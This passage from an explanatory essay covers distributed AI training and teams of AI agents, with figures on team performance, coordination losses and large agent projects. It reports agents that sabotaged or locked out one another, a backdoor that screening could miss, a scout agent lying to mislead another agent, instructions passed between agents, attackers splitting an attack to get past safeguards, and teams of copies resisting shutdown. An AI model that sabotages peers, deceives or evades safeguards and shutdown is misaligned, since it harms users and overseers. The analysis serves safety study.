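On average, 24.4 contributors sent an update in each round and the run used 16.9 of the updates, so about 31% were wasted. More than half of the waste arose because the run accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept extra contributors ready to replace any who left, so the 31% is not the share of contributors who were dishonest. The waste is still a drawback of working with strangers, and it is larger than the 5.5% of time that the chips spent on communication. The screening is also based on how updates affect the loss, so it could miss a backdoor like the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted.

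INTELLECT-2 gave strangers less power over the model by having them only produce attempts at problems, while trusted machines calculated the updates. A formula chose each worker's problems, so nobody could pick easy ones. Jaghouar and colleagues also sent new versions of the model through trusted servers, because direct exchanges would have exposed workers to attacks from one another. These precautions are easier in reinforcement learning, where checking an attempt takes much less work than producing it.

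### When one owner runs all the machines

A company that trains a model in its own data centres doesn't have to screen contributors or require proofs from its machines. Spreading the work over several sites doesn't give the people running them a motive to cheat. Premise 5 is therefore much weaker for a company with many sites than for a network of strangers.

A faulty chip can still return wrong numbers without stopping. If each site trains its own copy, taking the median of the sites' results or occasionally repeating a calculation can catch these errors with little extra work. An employee with access to the training software is more dangerous, because one change could reach every site at once and all the copies would agree on the wrong result.

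The company's customers also can't see which model answers them. FlashProve is meant for cases like this, where the machines may trust one another but an outsider has no reason to trust their owner. This problem exists even if the whole model runs in one room.

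## Dividing a task among whole copies of a model

A company or a group of volunteers can avoid most of the delays of a split model by putting a complete model at each site and dividing the task among the copies. Each copy works as an agent, which means it plans, uses tools such as web search or a code editor, and reads the results before its next step. The agents send one another only text and files.

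### Why distance costs so little

Suppose an agent works for a minute and then sends its findings to an agent in another city, and the message takes 100 milliseconds to arrive. The delay is 0.1 seconds out of 60.1, or 0.17% of the total time. By contrast, the four-site pipeline described earlier spends about two thirds of its time sending messages.

Bandwidth hardly matters either, because the messages are only text. But at 100 tokens per second, the first agent needs 10 seconds to write a 1,000-token report, and the second then has to read it. Writing and reading take up most of the time a team spends communicating, and they take just as long when the copies are in the same rack.

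Memory is a bigger obstacle, since most home computers can't hold a whole large model. But they could run smaller models directed by a large one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup in which Fable 5 planned the work and copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5 carried it out. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, this setup reached 96% of Fable 5's own performance at 46% of the cost.

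### The part that has to happen in order

Some steps of a task need the results of earlier ones, so extra agents can't start on them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents share the rest equally, the team is this many times as fast as one agent:

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a task takes one agent ten hours, including one hour of planning and assembly that only one agent can do. Ten agents would need 1.9 hours, so they would be 5.3 times as fast. Even a million agents would need slightly more than an hour.

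| Share of the work that has to happen in order | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The law assumes that coordination takes no time. If each agent in the ten-hour example added one minute of coordination to the total time, the fastest team would have about 23 agents and finish in 107 minutes. A team of 100 would take 165 minutes.

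Chips in one hall have an advantage over scattered chips because they can share one copy of the model for the sequential part and run separate copies for the rest. By Erdil's formula, 26 chips in one hall produce 236 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model, while a single chip with enough memory produces 24. The hall would therefore finish the sequential work in about six minutes, instead of the hour it takes a single chip. Ignoring coordination, 26 scattered chips would finish the ten-hour task in 81 minutes and the same chips in one hall in 27, with the entire difference coming from the sequential work.

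### One agent compared with several

Amdahl's law is about time and leaves out whether a team's answers are any good. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total number of tokens for reasoning. The teams had four structures:

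- In *independent* teams, the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In *centralised* teams, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In *decentralised* teams, the agents debate their answers in rounds.
- *Hybrid* teams have a lead agent, but the other agents can also message one another.

The table gives the highest and lowest changes in score that Kim and colleagues report for teams, relative to one agent.

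| Task | One agent's score | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
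| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads a company's filings. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall, in that order. One team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its tokens on messages.

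Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a type of task. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work, but not the office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9% and a debating team did better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The measure of how gains shrink as agents are added did not pass the strictest checks. The result that did pass supports a different claim, that teams do well on tasks that single agents do well on.

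The team's structure affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' reasoning to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. A lead agent catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer, whereas nobody checks the work of independent agents. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, compared with 54% for centralised teams and 53% for single agents.

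Equal token budgets match the condition of equal hardware, but they ignore any time a team saves by finishing sooner. The budgets were also small, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers often give teams far more computing. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent with several helpers, beat a single agent by over 90% on the company's own tests. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to the extra computing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* adds that developers often use teams where one agent would do better.

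There is less evidence on the best team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, and tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality.

Much larger teams can work well if the agents don't depend on one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Separate agents with assigned areas found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million tokens, about three times as many flaws per token. About half of the team's finds were outside the separate agents' assigned areas, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found only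 12 of the same flaws, so together they found more than either did alone.

### Where the losses come from

A single agent has everything it has read, but each agent in a team knows only part of what the team has read and has to judge which facts the others need. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. An agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. Discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows, as it does in human groups.

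Copies of one model also duplicate work, because they tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a team of agents to make impressive things, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but they still ran into similar problems separately.

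This similarity makes copies less useful for checking one another. Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong, and three copies vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The error rate for real copies is somewhere between the two.

Agents that change the same files interfere with one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. In the largest teams, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but conflicts with other changes kept most of them out of the game. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

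Contradictory orders can do more damage. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that somebody was obstructing them, and sabotaged one another's work. Most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The conflict came from how people had assigned the work, so putting all three agents in one building would not have prevented it.

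### What large teams have achieved

Even so, teams of agents have completed some very large projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work cost $20,000. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that a team of up to 10,000 agents proved the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. This settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Other projects include a prototype operating system, covered in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), and Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company has described in a published account.

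| Project | Agents | Time | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler able to build Linux | 16 | nearly 2,000 working sessions | No active intervention |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | One researcher occasionally set priorities |
| Prototype operating system | over 1,000 | 8 days | An engineer set the task, and one model coordinated the agents |
| Proof about the Navier–Stokes equations | up to 10,000 | 88 hours | Staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups |

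Rewriting the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step took AI agents 13 million lines of code. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements still to be proved in one shared structure. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform, describes this structure as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel.

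The tree dealt with the main causes of loss. An agent could see which statements still needed proofs, so it needed less context from the others and was less likely to repeat their work. Descriptions of each statement in ordinary language helped agents find results to reuse. Agents didn't have to trust one another's proofs, because Lean, the proof-checking program, rejected any with a mistake. The final proof used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems the team proved.

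This project would have worked well across distant sites. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would have taken one agent nearly two years at 100 tokens per second. That is about 24 gigabytes of text, which one home connection could upload in under an hour. Uploading one full training update for DeepSeek-V3 over the same connection would take about four days.

In November 2026, Mediasat reported that a team of 1,000 agents using the newer Fable 5.2 had repeated the work in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. If the first team had 60 agents, which roughly matches its token output, Amdahl's law would imply that only 0.1% of the work had to happen in order. Accounting for Fable 5.2 being up to 30% faster than its predecessor would raise that share to nearly 0.2%. These are rough estimates, since the newer model may also have needed fewer attempts. But even a proof, which looks like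 one long chain of reasoning, can consist mostly of parts that agents can work on at the same time.

The start-up Axiom Math used a looser arrangement for the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company imposed a partial hierarchy and let agents find their own tasks. The agents turned the text into about 16 million lines of checked code.

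The Navier–Stokes team had no existing proof to divide up, so it searched for one. OpenAI had groups of agents try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas from each group and gave them to the others. One of the groups that received these ideas found the proof. Searching this way is fast but wastes a lot of work. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of work by one agent, much of it on approaches that failed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

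Mathematics and programming tasks are well suited to division among copies of a model, because a proof checker or a test can reject bad work. In game design, where no program could check whether the result was fun, the same models made unplayable games.

### Misleading messages between agents

A team without such a checker has to rely on what its members report, which gives attackers another way to attack it. A language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a message from one agent can change what another does. Someone who controls one agent, or a web page that it reads, may be able to influence the rest of the team without breaking into any other machine.

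The protections described earlier don't stop misleading text that comes from a real member of the team. Encryption only keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages. A cryptographic proof can show that the right model processed the text, but not that the text was true.

Anthropic measured how much one dishonest colleague can mislead an agent. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and knew only what four scouts told it. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have noticed contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally coped better.

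The lying scout followed a script and sent only false facts. An attacker who adapted to the agent's replies or slipped instructions into the reports might do more harm. But the agent had no outside way to check a report, which most real teams have.

Agents that distrusted every unusual report would resist the lying scout but do even worse in the test with scattered facts, where groups failed partly because agents ignored one that had important information. Anthropic argues that people handle this problem with institutions, such as courts and reputations, that agents don't yet have. A lead agent can compare reports before passing them on, but if an attacker misleads the lead agent, the error can reach every agent.

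### Is a team of copies one divided AI?

Someone who thinks division weakens an AI could object that these teams are irrelevant. A thousand copies of Claude are a thousand AIs, so their success shows that AIs can cooperate, not that one AI can be divided without being weakened. Kim and colleagues' definitions support this view. They define a single agent as having one "reasoning locus", a loop in which one model takes in information, plans and acts, and they count a system with several such loops as a group.

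The objection is correct about a single line of thought. If a problem needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning, each depending on the ones before, a thousand copies won't solve it any faster than one. But people also call a whole product "an AI". Users of Anthropic's research assistant see it as one assistant, even though several agents work on each answer.

Another test of whether a system is one AI is how well it uses everything its parts know. By that standard, the groups of Mythos 5 agents that chose correctly 85% of the time were fairly close to being one AI, and the groups that managed 17% were not. Being one AI is then a matter of degree, and it depends more on the model and how the team shares information than on the distance between machines.

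If a team of whole copies counts as a divided AI, the claim that a divided AI is weaker is false for work that divides well, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the claim covers only a single model split across devices, it may be true, but we can't use it to judge what scattered hardware can do. A government worried about a dangerous project cares whether the machines can complete it, however many AIs are involved.

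The answer also affects safety testing. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to a group. In one case, hackers got past a model's safeguards by dividing an attack among several agents. An inspector who treats each copy as the AI would test only one copy and could miss what the copies can do together.

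A team of copies is also harder to shut down. A split model without spares stops when any site goes offline, but a team loses only one copy, and the rest can keep working. An order to switch off "the AI" would have to reach every copy. Rules based on the amount of computation used in training don't help, because that amount is the same however many copies are running.
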